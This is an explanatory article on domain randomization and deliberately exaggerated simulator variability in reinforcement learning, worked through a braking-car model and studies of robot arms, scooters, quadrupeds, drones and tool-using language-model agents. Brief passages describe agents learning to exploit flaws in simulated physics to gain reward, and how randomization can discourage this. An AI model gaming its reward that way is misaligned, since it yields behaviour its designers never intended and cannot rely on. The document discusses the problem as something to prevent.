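# Training reinforcement-learning agents on exaggerated simulator variability

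## Simulators, policies and the gap to the real world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. When mistakes could injure someone or destroy equipment, engineers usually train the agent in a simulator first. No simulator copies the world exactly, so engineers often vary properties such as friction, mass and delay during training. Some designers vary the simulated world more than they believe the real one varies, expecting that real conditions will then fall within the range the agent has already met. However, an agent trained largely on extreme conditions may behave worse in ordinary ones.

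A car approaching a stationary obstacle, on a road whose grip nobody has measured, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each moment the world is in some state s. For the car, take the state to be its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The agent picks an action a, here either full braking or none, and the world moves to a new state s'. Each step also yields a reward r, a single number. The car's designers might set a small penalty for every second of lost time and a very large one for a collision. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

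R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to choose an action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, J(π). For example, the agent learns at what distance to brake by trying many distances, and training shifts the policy towards those that earned more reward.

In practice, the agent seldom has access to the full state. Its sensor readings may be noisy or omit something important. For example, road grip determines how the car will slow down, but no ordinary instrument on the car measures it directly. The policy can then act only on the sensor readings it receives, sometimes with a memory of recent ones.

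### Why the practice happens in simulation

Deep reinforcement learning relies on random exploration, which can be dangerous on physical hardware, as Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. It also often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect. In an early experiment, described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used about 100 million simulated samples to train a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. A cluster of 100 processor cores generated the samples in roughly eight hours. At the arm's control step of 0.04 seconds, one real arm would have needed some 46 days of uninterrupted motion.

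The argument is even stronger for the braking car, because the agent will hit the obstacle repeatedly early in training. Designers can also simulate ice whenever they want, instead of waiting for the right weather at a test track.

### One simulator, many worlds

A simulator parameter is a number that fixes how the simulated world behaves, such as a friction coefficient, a mass or the delay between a command and its effect. The designers' best single estimate of all these numbers makes up the nominal conditions. Collect the parameters in a list θ, and the simulator becomes a whole family of worlds, each with its own transition rule

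p(s' | s, a, θ),

which gives the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s. In the car example θ contains one number, the grip μ. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), then over a short time step Δt with the brakes fully on,

d' = d − vΔt and v' = v − μgΔt.

This rule is deterministic once μ is fixed, but each value of μ gives a different rule and so a different world.

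To train on the family, the designers choose a training distribution ρ(θ), the probabilities with which the simulator draws its parameters. At the start of each episode it draws one θ, holds it fixed until the episode ends, and then draws again. The policy's score is now an average over two kinds of luck:

J(π) = E over θ ~ ρ of [ E( R | π, θ ) ].

The inner average is over the randomness that remains within one world, and the outer average is over the random choice of world. In their review of the field, *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022) identify the outer average as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Because of this average, a condition with zero probability under ρ has no effect on the score. If the simulator never draws ice, a policy that always crashes on ice loses no return for it.

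Simulator parameters are usually drawn once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues remark that this choice has no rigorous theoretical justification. Their reasons for it are practical. Redrawing at every time step would greatly increase the variance of the results and can produce unrealistic motion. For example, if the cubes in a simulated stack change size mid-episode, they overlap or lose contact, and the stack appears to move by itself. Some quantities need to change within an episode. Peng and colleagues held masses and damping fixed within each episode but redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at each step. For the car, a single draw per episode means the agent never encounters a road that changes from asphalt to ice halfway through a stop, unless the designers build such roads into the simulator.

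The training distribution can represent uncertainty about the simulator's calibration, real variation in the world, or both, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The puck in the arm experiment had one real mass, so the range of simulated masses represented uncertainty about calibration. Road grip changes from day to day, so a range of grips can represent real variation as well as uncertainty.

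### Where simulation and reality part

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference in a particular policy's expected return between the two worlds, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but according to the survey nobody needs to, because a policy transfers if it is robust to the differences that remain. A small performance gap does not prove that a policy is good, since a policy that fails equally often in simulation and in reality has a gap of zero.

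Part of the reality gap comes from wrong parameter values. If the designers set the tyres' friction coefficient to 0.8 and it is really 0.7, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs nearly 4 metres more to stop than the simulator predicts. Muratore and colleagues note that robotics simulators often underestimate friction, and that the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the robot moving.

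Other errors come from effects that the simulator lacks, so no parameter value can correct them. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery, whose voltage drops under load, with temperature and with age. The motors then deliver less torque than the policy relies on, and simulators rarely model this. Real robot links also bend, gears have play, and parts wear. In the braking example, the simulator assumes constant grip throughout the stop, but a real car's grip changes with speed and rubber temperature.

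Sensors also add errors. Many simulators model sensor noise as Gaussian with a fixed spread, but according to the survey, real noise is often correlated over time and dependent on motion, lighting and surface. A range sensor that reads one metre too long makes the car brake one metre too late, and if the error persists from one reading to the next, averaging the readings does not remove it.

Delay is easy to overlook because simulated motors commonly respond at once, while real ones lag, and the electronics and communication links between policy and motor add more delay. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 4 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is as large as the effect of the grip error above. In the puck experiment, delay and sensor noise mattered more than the physical constants that Peng and colleagues tested. Their full method succeeded in 89 per cent of trials on the real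 arm. Success fell to 29 per cent when they trained with a fixed time between actions, to 25 per cent without sensor noise, and to 64 per cent with fixed masses for the arm's links. Each figure comes from only 12 to 28 real trials, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact values.

The textbook-length *Physical AI* (2026) adds two causes of the gap that have little to do with physics. A distribution gap arises when training does not cover the starting states, objects and tasks that the robot meets. An objective gap arises when success in the simulator does not mean success in reality. For example, a simulator may record a success when a part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

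Training can make all of these errors worse. If exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics earns reward, the agent may well learn to do it. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings of policies that did this and produced behaviour impossible in the real world.

### System identification and domain randomization

One response is to improve the estimate of θ through system identification, which estimates the simulator parameters from measurements of the real system, typically by minimising the squared difference between simulated and recorded motion. For the car, this takes one brake test. Full braking on a level road decelerates the car at μg, so dividing the measured deceleration by g gives the grip μ. A reading of 7.8 m/s² gives a grip of 0.8 for that road on that day.

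Calibrating a simulator to match a complicated machine is slow and prone to error, as Tobin and colleagues complained, and it doesn't add physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues still call it crucial to successful transfer in navigation, walking and manipulation.

Domain randomization draws the simulator parameters at random during training, so that one policy must work in many versions of the world. Tobin and colleagues proposed the modern form of the hypothesis, which is that a model trained with enough simulator variability will work in the real world without further training, because reality will look like one more variation. They tested it on vision rather than control, training a neural network to locate simple objects on a table. The training images were crude renderings with random textures, lights and camera positions, and were not meant to look realistic.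 The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones, so a gap remained but was small enough for the network to be usable.

The puck experiment, later in the same year, applied the idea to physics. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters, some of them very widely. The mass of each arm link ranged from a quarter of its default to four times the default, and joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the default. A policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its real-world trials. A memoryless policy of the same simple type, trained with randomization, succeeded in 67 per cent of twelve trials. This is a fairer comparison than the 89 per cent mentioned earlier, which came from a policy that also had a memory and could infer the present conditions from recent motion. Most of the improvement therefore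 came from randomization alone, and memory added to it.

The idea is older than its name. Tobin and colleagues credited several predecessors, including a team that had planned a small humanoid robot's movements across a set of differing physical models. A review by Muratore and colleagues goes back further, to researchers who added random noise to simulated sensors and motors, and considers their work arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The scale changed after 2017. A team at OpenAI used randomized simulation to train a robotic hand to turn objects in its fingers, and then to solve a Rubik's cube by widening the range of randomization as the policy improved. Four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing followed.

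The walking and racing projects do not show what randomization can do by itself, because their designers also used system identification, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite them as successes of that method too. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers normally build and calibrate a simulator close to the real system first, then randomize around it so that the range covers what the real world may do. The arm experiment was an exception that used little calibration, and Peng and colleagues thought that more would probably have improved the result. Nearly a decade later, researchers still use randomized dynamics as a baseline for newer methods. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on controlling several robots at once, describes it as a baseline and names slower training as a common drawback.

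### The braking car in numbers

Suppose the car travels at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a level road. To stop, the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy, ½mv². Friction supplies a force of μmg over the braking distance D. Setting ½mv² equal to μmgD cancels the mass and gives

D = v²/(2μg).

The technical consultancy Teconer (2022) gives a typical grip (μ) of 0.80 ± 0.10 for a dry road, depending on tyre and surface. A designer planning only for dry roads might draw μ between 0.7 and 0.9 in training. The policy observes speed and distance but not grip, so it must use one braking point for the whole range. If the penalty for collisions is heavy enough, training will settle on the braking distance needed at μ = 0.7, about 29 metres.

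| Grip μ | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Result of braking fully from 29.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.7 m | stops 6.5 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | stops 3.6 m short |
| 0.7 | 29.1 m | stops just at the obstacle |
| 0.2 | 101.9 m | hits it at 16.9 m/s |
| 0.1 | 203.9 m | hits it at 18.5 m/s |

On ice with a grip of 0.2, the car should start braking 102 metres before the obstacle. It starts at 29 metres and reaches the obstacle with most of its speed left. Its braking was correct for the roads in its training, but none of them was this slippery. The value 0.2 is illustrative. Accident investigators have typically assumed about 0.10 for locked wheels on ice, but *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports tests in which friction varied widely between tyres, temperatures and kinds of ice.

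The assumption that the car cannot sense grip is a simplification, but a fair one for normal driving. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction only at the limit of the tyres' grip. Some methods try to infer it earlier from the small amount of slip in gentle driving, but the signal is noisy and does not always correspond to friction across different surfaces. Cars that share maps of measured grip could one day warn the policy in advance. Without such a warning, the first clear evidence of ice comes from hard braking, and this policy does not brake until 29 metres from the obstacle.

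## What counts as exaggerated variability

The braking policy failed on ice because its designers drew grip only from the dry-road range, 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose they draw it from 0.1 to 0.9 instead. This range is realistic for a car that will drive through Nordic winters, but most of it is far outside what a shuttle on a dry indoor track will meet. The training distribution is the same in both cases, so it can be called exaggerated only relative to an estimate of real variation.

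Write p̂(θ) for that estimate, meaning the designers' best judgement of how likely each condition is in deployment. It covers real changes, such as the weather, as well as uncertainty about fixed quantities, such as the mass of a part that nobody has weighed. The training distribution ρ(θ) exaggerates variability if the designers deliberately make rare or extreme conditions more likely than p̂ does. The ratio

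w(θ) = ρ(θ) / p̂(θ)

measures the exaggeration for each condition. For example, if the designers expect ice at one stop in a hundred but simulate it at one in four, w is 25 for ice. Probabilities must add up to one, so w then has to fall below 1 elsewhere. Here it is 0.76 for roads without ice, so the agent gets less practice on ordinary roads and may become worse at them. If the designers simulate something they believe to be impossible, p̂ is zero and w is infinite.

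Ordinary domain randomization keeps to plausible conditions, but the line between it and exaggerated variability is not sharp. If real dry-road grip values cluster around 0.8, a designer who samples uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9 already gives the edges more weight than they have in reality, perhaps only because a uniform distribution is easy to program. The definition excludes cases like this by requiring the exaggeration to be deliberate.

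### Forms of exaggeration

In *Scooter-Driving Humanoid Robot*, Roux, Saeedvand and Baltes (2026) trained a policy to balance and steer a commercial scooter using the arms of a full-sized humanoid robot, while a human operator set the heading and speed. Their project is a good test of the definition because they state where each of their training ranges came from.

The most familiar form of exaggeration is a range wider than the measured or expected one. Roux and colleagues' robot never sits in exactly the same place twice, so they estimated how far its position might vary and widened that range to make sure it included the true position. In training, they varied the seat position by up to 10 centimetres forwards, backwards and sideways.

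Designers can also make rare events frequent without adding new conditions. For example, they can simulate ice at every fourth stop while keeping grip no lower than it gets on real roads.

Simulated disturbances and sensor errors can exceed their specifications. For example, the car's designers might simulate range errors of three metres for a sensor that its manufacturer rates at one metre. In the scooter simulator, a sideways push of up to 20 newtons acted on the robot's head and changed every ten seconds. Roux and colleagues had no measurements for this push and chose a broad margin. Other designers let an algorithm search for the most damaging push, a form of worst-case training.

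Finally, some settings are pathological, meaning they could not occur. The scooter's simulated gravity ranged from 9.32 to 10.3 m/s², but real gravity at sea level ranges only from about 9.78 at the equator to 9.83 at the poles.

| Quantity | Training range | Stated origin | Exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the measured roll angle | standard deviation 0.003 rad | datasheet and real recordings | above the datasheet, but not clearly above reality |
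| Sideways seat position | ±10 cm | estimate, deliberately widened | yes |
| Steering damping | 25–200% of nominal | system identification | no, the measurement left it uncertain |
| Gravity | 9.32–10.3 m/s² | engineering judgement | yes, impossible at sea level |
| Mass of each body | 95–105% of nominal | engineering judgement | no, narrower than in real use with a passenger |

Roux and colleagues set the sensor noise above the manufacturer's datasheet, but they also took account of the spread in recordings from the real machine. A datasheet describes the sensor by itself, and a sensor on a moving scooter may well be noisier. Noise above the datasheet is therefore exaggerated only if it also exceeds the best estimate of noise in use.

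The steering damping has a very wide range for a different reason. Roux and colleagues sent a sweep of steering commands to the real robot, then tried 4,141 combinations of stiffness and damping in the simulated controller to find those that reproduced the robot's response. Damping values from 30 to 1,000 fitted almost equally well, as long as the ratio of stiffness to damping stayed near 4.7. The measurement could not narrow the damping further, so the wide range belongs in p̂ and is not an exaggeration.

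If anything, the simulated range for mass was too narrow. The robot also carried a 70-kilogram passenger, which would change the mass by 5 per cent only if the robot and scooter together weighed 1.4 tonnes. It still completed 8 of 11 runs with the passenger, compared with 14 of 16 without. The same simulator can therefore exaggerate some kinds of variation and understate others.

Randomization as a whole clearly mattered, since a policy trained without it failed every trial on the real scooter, while the full system succeeded in 88 per cent. Removing only the variation in the steering controller's settings reduced success to 45 per cent, and removing only the variation in command delay reduced it to 63 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run and a small number of trials. Roux and colleagues also switched the randomization off rather than narrowing it to plausible ranges, so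 their results do not show whether deliberately widening the ranges helped.

### Is it data augmentation?

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, called a label. Data augmentation makes extra examples by altering existing ones. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays the same. Whether flipping works depends on the task, since a flipped letter b looks like a d.

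Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, give a corresponding condition for agents that learn from images. Let Q(o, a) be the expected return when the agent sees observation o, takes action a and then continues with its policy. An alteration τ of the image has what they call optimality invariance if

Q(o, a) = Q(τ(o), a)

for every observation and action, and the policy's choice also stays the same. Cropping the edges of an image usually satisfies this if the robot stands in the middle. Flipping or rotating the image may not, because directions matter to a robot, and the programmer then has to adjust the action as well. Ma and colleagues also describe stronger alterations, such as changed colours, aimed at features that designers expect to differ in deployment. These can help a policy to generalise, but they can also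 make training unstable.

Roux and colleagues simulated 2,048 scooters and created mirrored data for another 2,048 by reversing the signs of the roll, heading error, turning rates and steering angle. They also reversed the steering command, because a scooter falling to the left needs the opposite steering from one falling to the right. If u(o) is the steering command for observation o and o' is its mirror image, then u(o') = −u(o). The mirroring doubles the data without adding new physical conditions. When they removed it and a reward term that encouraged symmetrical steering, success on the real scooter stayed at 88 per cent, but reaching that level took about 8 hours of training instead of 5.5.

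Changing friction, by contrast, can change the best action. In the braking example, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop at a grip of 0.8 and 101.9 metres at 0.2. At 60 metres, it should therefore keep driving on the dry road but brake fully on the ice. Beyond 101.9 metres, it should not brake yet on either surface. Within 25.5 metres, it should brake on both, provided that a slower collision carries a smaller penalty. A smaller change in grip affects fewer situations. Between grips of 0.8 and 0.7, the best action differs only over a 3.6-metre range.

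Other physical changes do not change the best action. For example, doubling the car's mass does not affect its stopping distance in this simple model. An altered simulator preserves the best policy if the best action remains the same in every situation the car can reach, even if the returns change.

Sensor noise can change the best response to a reading, even though it doesn't change the physics. Suppose the grip is known to be 0.8 and the range sensor may be wrong by up to one metre. A car that must never collide should brake when the reading falls to 26.5 metres. If the designers simulate errors of up to five metres, it should brake at 30.5 metres.

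In supervised learning, altering an example in a way that changes the right answer makes its label false. A simulator does not have this problem, because it computes what happens when the car brakes on ice and gives the correct reward for those conditions. Difficulty arises when the policy cannot tell different conditions apart. The braking car cannot sense grip, so at 60 metres its policy must choose the same action on asphalt and ice.

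The terminology varies. Ma and colleagues reserve "data augmentation" for changes made to observations after the simulator has produced the image. They exclude domain randomization because it changes the simulator's own parameters. They describe the aim of domain randomization as bringing those parameters as close to reality as possible, so that term does not fit exaggeration either. "Data augmentation" suits the cropped images and the mirrored scooters, but it is misleading for altered friction because it suggests that the right answer carries over from one simulated world to another.

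### Noise wrappers and random exploration

Some designers add noise without having any particular real variation in mind. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) tested generic wrappers, pieces of code that sit between the simulator and the agent. Some altered observations, some altered rewards, and one ended episodes early. The noise rate controlled how often each wrapper acted, from 1 per cent of the time to always.

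Khraishi and Okhrati trained three standard algorithms on five simulated movement tasks and tested the policies without noise. The largest improvements in return were about 90 per cent for PPO, 34 per cent for SAC and 19 per cent for TD3. These are the best results from many combinations of wrapper, noise rate and task, so luck probably inflates them. Returns also varied greatly between training runs. In the 90 per cent case, the average rose from 1,806 to 3,425, with standard deviations of 1,207 and 1,481. Other combinations made performance worse, and strong observation noise failed with TD3 at every noise rate.

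Only some of these wrappers exaggerate variability. Observation noise does, because the test conditions had none. A deployed policy normally chooses its actions without receiving a reward, so reward noise has no real variation to exaggerate. The wrapper behind the 90 per cent gain occasionally multiplied the reward by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. This leaves the expected reward, and therefore the best policy, unchanged, so the gain did not come from practice in harder conditions.

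Random exploration adds noise to the agent's behaviour rather than to its world. For example, the agent may occasionally brake 80 metres away on a dry road to see what return this earns. The road responds to braking exactly as before, and designers usually switch exploration off after training. Khraishi and Okhrati left action noise out of their study for this reason. The scooter simulator, by contrast, added an error of up to 0.05 radians to each steering command after the policy had chosen it. This changes the world because the scooter no longer steers exactly as the policy commands.

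The same distinctions apply to language-model agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) based its training disturbances on documented failures, such as mistyped requests and two tools with the same name, but applied them to every training example, so it exaggerated mainly their frequency. The resulting model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks was 0.643, compared with 0.638 for a model trained on clean examples, a difference well within the margin of error. These disturbances changed the text that the agent read but generally not which tool was right. A tool that fails mid-task calls for a different action, such as trying again, and two studies of longer tasks found more harm from frequent disturbances. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made tools fail at random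 while training a travel-planning agent, then tested it without failures. Performance was roughly stable for failure rates up to 5 per cent per call and fell clearly at 10 per cent. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined faulty tools with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds. On undisturbed food-delivery tasks, an agent trained with noise in at most half of its attempts scored 22.25, compared with 21.25 for one trained without noise and 14.75 for one trained with noise in every attempt.

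### Impossible settings

No real road has zero friction. With a friction coefficient of 0, braking doesn't slow the car, so it hits the obstacle at 20 metres per second whether or not it brakes. Every action earns the same return, so the agent learns nothing from the episode about when to brake. A coefficient of 0.05 is lower than the usual estimate for ice, but there is still a best point to brake, 408 metres from the obstacle, which the agent could learn if its sensor reaches that far.

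An impossible parameter value can still produce possible behaviour. In the braking model, the car's deceleration depends only on the product μg, so a gravity of 9.32 m/s² with a grip of 0.80 gives the same stop as normal gravity with a grip of 0.76, which is an ordinary dry road. The scooter's gravity range may similarly compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator, although Roux and colleagues justify it only by engineering judgement. When deciding whether a setting is pathological, designers should therefore consider whether the resulting motion could occur, as well as whether the parameter value is realistic.

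Parameters can also be plausible one by one but impossible together. Suppose the car has a thermometer, and the simulator draws grip μ and road temperature T independently, with each range matching a real year of weather. The joint distribution is then

ρ(μ, T) = ρ(μ) ρ(T),

whereas in reality icy grip and a road temperature of 20 °C never occur together. If the road is warmer than 5 °C in 70 per cent of the draws, then 70 per cent of the icy stops also take place on roads warmer than 5 °C. Designers who check one range at a time will not notice.

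The mistake also removes useful information. On real roads, a warm surface rules out ice, so a car with a thermometer could safely brake later when the road is warm. In this simulator, temperature is unrelated to grip, so the agent learns to ignore it. Designers can avoid the problem by sampling the weather first and then choosing a grip and a temperature that fit it.

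## Why training on exaggerated conditions can produce robustness

The argument for widening a simulator's ranges has three premises:

- Coverage: the real system behaves like some world within the trained range.
- Competence: training produces a policy that performs acceptably in every world within that range.
- Carry-over: the policy also performs acceptably in worlds that the simulator never drew, and under effects that it does not model.

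A policy has to generalize beyond its training worlds to work on a real machine, because training draws only a finite number of worlds and no choice of simulator parameters reproduces the machine exactly. It would not need to generalize if the simulator's range included the real machine and the policy handled every world in that range.

Carry-over from simulation to reality is sometimes easy to prove. In a real stop, grip changes with the car's speed, so no constant μ matches it. But if the grip stays between 0.7 and 0.8, the stopping distance must lie between 25.5 and 29.1 metres, and a policy that is safe at both 0.7 and 0.8 is safe for the real stop. The proof works because more grip always shortens the stop, and few robots have conditions that can be ordered so simply.

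### What widening does to coverage and competence

Suppose the designers enlarge a set of worlds Θ to a set Θ' that contains it. A real system that behaves like a member of Θ also behaves like a member of Θ', so widening can only help coverage. Competence becomes harder to achieve. If J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in world θ, then

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ' of J(π, θ) ] ≤ max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ) ],

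because a policy for Θ' must cope with every world in Θ and some others as well.

In the braking example, widening the range of grips from 0.7–0.9 to 0.1–0.9 moves the safe braking point from 29 to 204 metres before the obstacle. On an ordinary dry road with a grip of 0.8, a car that keeps its brakes on from that point stops 178 metres short of the obstacle. The policy is still competent if acceptable performance only means avoiding collisions, but probably not if the car must also reach a destination.

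Widening one parameter can also compensate for an effect that the simulator lacks. Suppose the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, while the simulated ones respond at once. At a grip of 0.7, the real car needs 33.1 metres to stop, including the 4 metres it travels during the delay. The simulated car needs 34 metres at a grip of 0.6. Extending the range to 0.6 therefore produces a policy that also brakes early enough to allow for the delay, even if the designers never expect a dry road to be that slippery. This is a good reason to exaggerate a parameter beyond its real limits, but it works only when both errors call for the same correction. A wider range of grips would not help a car that pulls to one side under braking, because changing the grip does not move the simulated car sideways.

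### Why competence might carry over

A policy trained in a single simulator can depend on details that are true only there. If the simulated grip is always 0.80, the car learns to brake at 25.5 metres with no margin. At a real grip of 0.79, it hits the obstacle at 2.2 metres per second. Varying the grip during training lowers this policy's return, so the agent learns to brake earlier.

The same reasoning applies to flaws in the simulated physics. Suppose a trick gains b in a fraction q of the simulated worlds and loses c in the others. It raises the average return only if

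qb > (1 − q)c.

Randomizing the simulator can make it less worthwhile for an agent to exploit a simulator flaw. Suppose a trick that relies on the flaw works in a fraction q of the simulated worlds and lowers the agent's reward in the rest. With one flawed simulator, q is 1, so any gain in reward makes the trick worth using. If the trick works in only one world in ten, the gain must be more than nine times the loss. But if every simulated world shares the flaw, q is still 1 and randomization does not discourage the trick.

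Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, describe a controller that could swing up a pendulum hinged to a motorised cart in one noiseless simulator but failed on the real cart. There, it switched the motor between roughly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, and within about two seconds the cart slipped and a plastic wheel broke. Xu and Tran suspected that signal noise and errors in the model were the cause. A second controller, which only had to keep the pendulum upright, worked on the real cart without randomization, even when they tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees off vertical. The need for varied training therefore depends on the task as well as the machine. Their eventual swing-up controller combined randomized parameters with a filter that smoothed the voltage, so its success cannot be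 attributed to randomization alone.

Varied physics also takes the agent to states it would otherwise miss. With fixed grip, a fixed starting speed and no noise, a trained car passes each point on the road at the same speed every time. If the real car is still travelling at 18 metres per second when it is 15 metres from the obstacle, it may be in a state that training never reached, where the network's output is little better than a guess. When the grip varies in training, the car often arrives too fast or too slow, and the agent earns more return if it learns to correct the error.

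Random exploration can provide some of this practice too. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot, Laikago, to follow forward-moving gaits in a simulator with fixed physics. They could then make the real robot walk sideways by adding a false sideways speed to its velocity estimate, because the policy moved the other way to cancel it. They attributed this unplanned ability to random actions during training, which had put the robot in similar states.

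Memory also supports carry-over, because a policy that remembers recent events can infer the present conditions. If the car brakes for 0.2 seconds at a distance of 210 metres, its speed falls by 1.6 metres per second at a grip of 0.8, but by only 0.2 at a grip of 0.1. A policy that remembers the earlier speed can release the brakes on the dry road and keep braking on ice. In this model, the test delays the car by less than a second on the dry road, whereas a policy that always prepares for ice stops 178 metres short there. Memory can therefore reduce much of the conflict between handling a wide range of conditions and performing well in each.

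Peng and colleagues considered two ways to use memory in their puck experiment. An explicit estimator takes the recent states and actions, predicts the simulator parameters and passes its prediction to the policy. Its designers must decide in advance which parameters to estimate, and the real arm may differ from the simulator in ways that none of those parameters describe. Peng and colleagues instead used a recurrent network, which carries a summary z of past states and actions from one step to the next. The policy has the form

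π(a | s, z),

and training determines what z should contain. A second network estimated the expected return during training and received the true simulator parameters, which made its feedback to the policy more reliable. The policy never received those parameters, so it could run on the real arm without them.

### A robot arm, a quadruped and a drone

In the puck experiment, the policy trained without randomization always failed on the real arm, while those trained with it usually succeeded. This supports the argument as a whole but does not show which premise explains the success. Peng and colleagues had calibrated their simulator only roughly, so nobody knew whether the real arm behaved like any of the simulated ones. If it did, the result supports the premises of coverage and competence. Otherwise, the policies' competence must have carried over to an arm outside the simulated range.

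Another early result supports carry-over more clearly. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated ground that was always rigid. The real robot then walked over natural ground that included mud, snow and thick vegetation. Training did not strictly cover ground that gives way under a foot, but the policy still worked. It used no cameras and relied on a history of readings from the robot's own joints and body. One plausible explanation is that a foot sinking into mud produces readings similar to those from a foot landing on a lower step than expected, and that the same correction works for both. The outdoor walks alone cannot confirm this. The simulator's accuracy may also have mattered, since Xie and colleagues note that earlier work on ANYmal had needed a better model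 of its motors.

A more recent experiment tests competence alone. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) present software that connects learning algorithms to Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. In one demonstration, they trained two policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. One policy always trained with the same drone. For the other, they multiplied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. They tested both policies on 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters. The policy trained with variation scored 643 on average, compared with 440 for the other.

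Chance variation between training runs probably does not explain all of the 46 per cent gap. When Haridevan and colleagues repeated the training for a simpler hovering task with different random seeds, the final returns varied by about 7 per cent. Results for the harder pendulum task may vary more, and Haridevan and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated that training.

Practice with varied drones therefore seems to have improved performance across varied drones, which is what competence requires. The tests were simulated and apparently used the same 10 per cent range as the training, so they provide little evidence about coverage or carry-over. The range is also modest enough to count as ordinary randomization. Haridevan and colleagues do not report scores for the nominal drone, so the effect on performance in typical cases is unknown. The policy trained with varied parameters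 scored lower during training, at 398 compared with 428, but it was facing a more varied set of drones. They also flew a policy on a real drone, but its task was to follow a path rather than balance a pendulum.

### A mathematical guarantee and its conditions

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Xiaoyu Chen, Jiachen Hu and colleagues worked out how much return a policy can lose because it trained on many worlds instead of the real one. They defined the loss as

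Gap(π) = V*(real world) − V^π(real world),

where V^π is the policy's expected total reward over H steps, and V* is the highest total that any policy could achieve in the real world. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the gap cannot exceed H.

Their main result for a finite simulator depends on four conditions. The simulator contains M worlds, and one of them is exactly the real world, which amounts to assuming coverage. The policy can remember everything that has happened in the episode. Training draws the worlds equally often and finds the policy with the highest possible average return. Finally, in every world a suitable policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Under these conditions,

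Gap(π) ≤ constant × D√(M³H log(MH)).

The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the task length H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The policy can use some early steps to find out which world it is in and then act accordingly, as the car does when it tests its brakes. If every pair of worlds differs noticeably in at least one situation, the total loss grows more slowly, as a power of log H. Without memory, the policy cannot identify its world, and the guarantee no longer holds.

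One step of the proof helps explain why designers might exaggerate rare conditions. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every world. The policy with the best average return must then lose at most C on average. Losses cannot be negative, so in a world that makes up a fraction ρ of training, its loss is at most C/ρ. If ice appears in one episode in a hundred, this limit is 100C. If the designers raise the frequency to one in four, the limit falls to 4C, while the limit for ordinary roads rises only from 1.01C to 1.33C. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, but they show how exaggerating ice can greatly improve protection there while weakening it only slightly elsewhere.

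The guarantee weakens quickly as the simulator's range of conditions widens. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound is smaller than H, the largest possible loss, only when H exceeds D²M³. With D = 10 and M = 10, H must exceed 100,000 steps, or just over an hour at the arm's control step of 0.04 seconds. With M = 100, it must exceed 100 million steps, or 46 days. A policy may perform well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

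The condition on D is a bigger problem when failures are severe, because it rules out mistakes that can't be undone. Chen, Hu and colleagues gave an example that amounts to a choice between M doors. In each world, a different door leads to a reward at every later step, and the others lead to rooms with no reward and no exit. The agent has no information about which door is right, so with ten doors it chooses wrongly nine times in ten, however well it has trained. A collision is also a state with no exit, so the theorem does not cover the braking car. The car's brake test helps only because it reveals the grip while there is still room to stop.

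The policy with the best average return may not use a test even when one is available. In another example from the same paper, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at each step in every world. A second action gives less than 0.25 in all worlds but one, where it gives 1. If there are more than about 4H worlds, where H is the number of steps in an episode, trying the second action even once lowers the average return, because the loss in the other worlds outweighs the gain in the exceptional one. The best policy on average therefore never tries it, and gets only half of the possible reward in the exceptional world.

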